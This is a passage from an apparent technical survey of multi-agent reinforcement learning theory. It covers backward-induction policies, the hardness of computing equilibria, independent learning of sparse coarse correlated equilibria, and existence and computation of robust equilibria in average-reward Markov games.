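In the two-state example, backward induction produces policies that keep changing as the number of remaining steps grows. With one to eight steps left, player 1 should keep, send, send, keep, keep, keep, send and send. Player 2 goes through a similar cycle one step behind. The players need a shared clock and a table with a row for every step. The table is short at $\gamma=1/2$, but at $\gamma=0.99$ it needs 459 rows for an error of 0.01.

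If both players move at once and their interests differ, finding a Nash equilibrium at each of the $H$ stages may be PPAD-hard. Truncation then gives polynomial-time algorithms only for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, which need a mediator at every step.

### Learning without a mediator

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, ask whether players can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium when each sees only its own feedback and they share no messages or random bits. After $T$ rounds of learning, the natural output is the average of what they played, which is a mixture of $T$ sets of independent policies. This mixture is sparse if $T$ is polynomial.

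If PPAD-ETH holds, then for any fixed discount factor no polynomial-time algorithm finds a sparse coarse correlated equilibrium at every inverse-polynomial accuracy. This does not conflict with the linear programmes, because a mediator who draws a new joint action at every state and step is in effect mixing over a very large number of policies.

They also give a learning rule whose error after $T$ episodes of an $H$-step game is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, so the number of episodes needed for a fixed error grows exponentially with $H$. A discounted game can be cut off after a number of steps that grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which makes the number of episodes quasi-polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. That number is still large in practice. With a cut-off at five steps and a target error of 0.05, the formula gives nearly nine million episodes before constant factors.

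### Long-run averages

In a system that runs for a long time, such as a warehouse or a communication network, players may care about the average reward per step and not about when each reward arrives. This average can jump when a policy changes slightly. Suppose a player earns 1 per step in a state, and one of its actions lets nature send play, with probability up to 0.1, to a state where it earns 0 forever. The player's worst-case average is 1 if it never uses this action and 0 if it uses it with any positive probability. The normalised discounted payoff changes smoothly. At $\gamma=0.99$, using the action 1% of the time lowers it from 1 to 0.91.

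Because of such jumps, an equilibrium may not exist. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* constructs a zero-sum robust game with three states and two actions that has no stationary robust equilibrium. The paper then assumes irreducibility: for every deterministic joint policy and every model in the uncertainty set, play keeps returning to every state. The average then does not depend on the starting state, and a player's best responses come from solving

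$$g+h(s)=\max_{\pi_i}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(s)}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,h(s')\Big],$$

where $g$ is the average reward and $h(s)$ measures the advantage of being in state $s$. The set of best responses is convex and varies suitably with the opponents' policies, so a fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium. A second proof covers weakly communicating games, which may have several groups of states that play cannot leave.

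Irreducibility depends on the uncertainty set. Contamination with $\beta<1$ never removes a nominal transition, so an irreducible nominal game stays irreducible. A total-variation ball of radius $\beta$ can remove any transition whose probability is at most $\beta$, and removing one may be enough to confine play to a subset of the states.

The paper's Robust Nash-Iteration computes an equilibrium by repeatedly solving stage games built from the current values. It converges under further assumptions on the game, and it uses an oracle that returns a Nash equilibrium of any matrix game. The stage games are general-sum, so the oracle must solve a PPAD-hard problem and the convergence proof gives no polynomial running time. A second method replaces the oracle with gradient steps that reduce an error whose minimisers are the robust equilibria, but it is guaranteed only to converge to a stationary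 point, which may not be a minimiser.

The paper also proves that robust equilibria of discounted games approximate those of the average-reward game as $\gamma$ approaches 1. However, Lu and colleagues cite a result of Boros and colleagues that an exact solution may require $\gamma$ exponentially close to 1, even with one player and one chance state. Plain iteration is then again exponentially slow.

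Uniform contamination avoids the problem. Nature's worst choice is always the player's least valuable state, and between two of its interventions the player collects rewards for $1/\beta$ steps on average, so the player's robust average reward is

$$g_i=\beta\,\min_s U_i(s),$$

where $U_i$ is its value in the nominal game with discount factor $1-\beta$. A stationary equilibrium of that discounted game, in which no player can gain from any state, is therefore a robust equilibrium of the average-reward game, even if the nominal game is not irreducible. For zero-sum rewards, the number of rounds grows only as $1/\beta$, up to logarithms.
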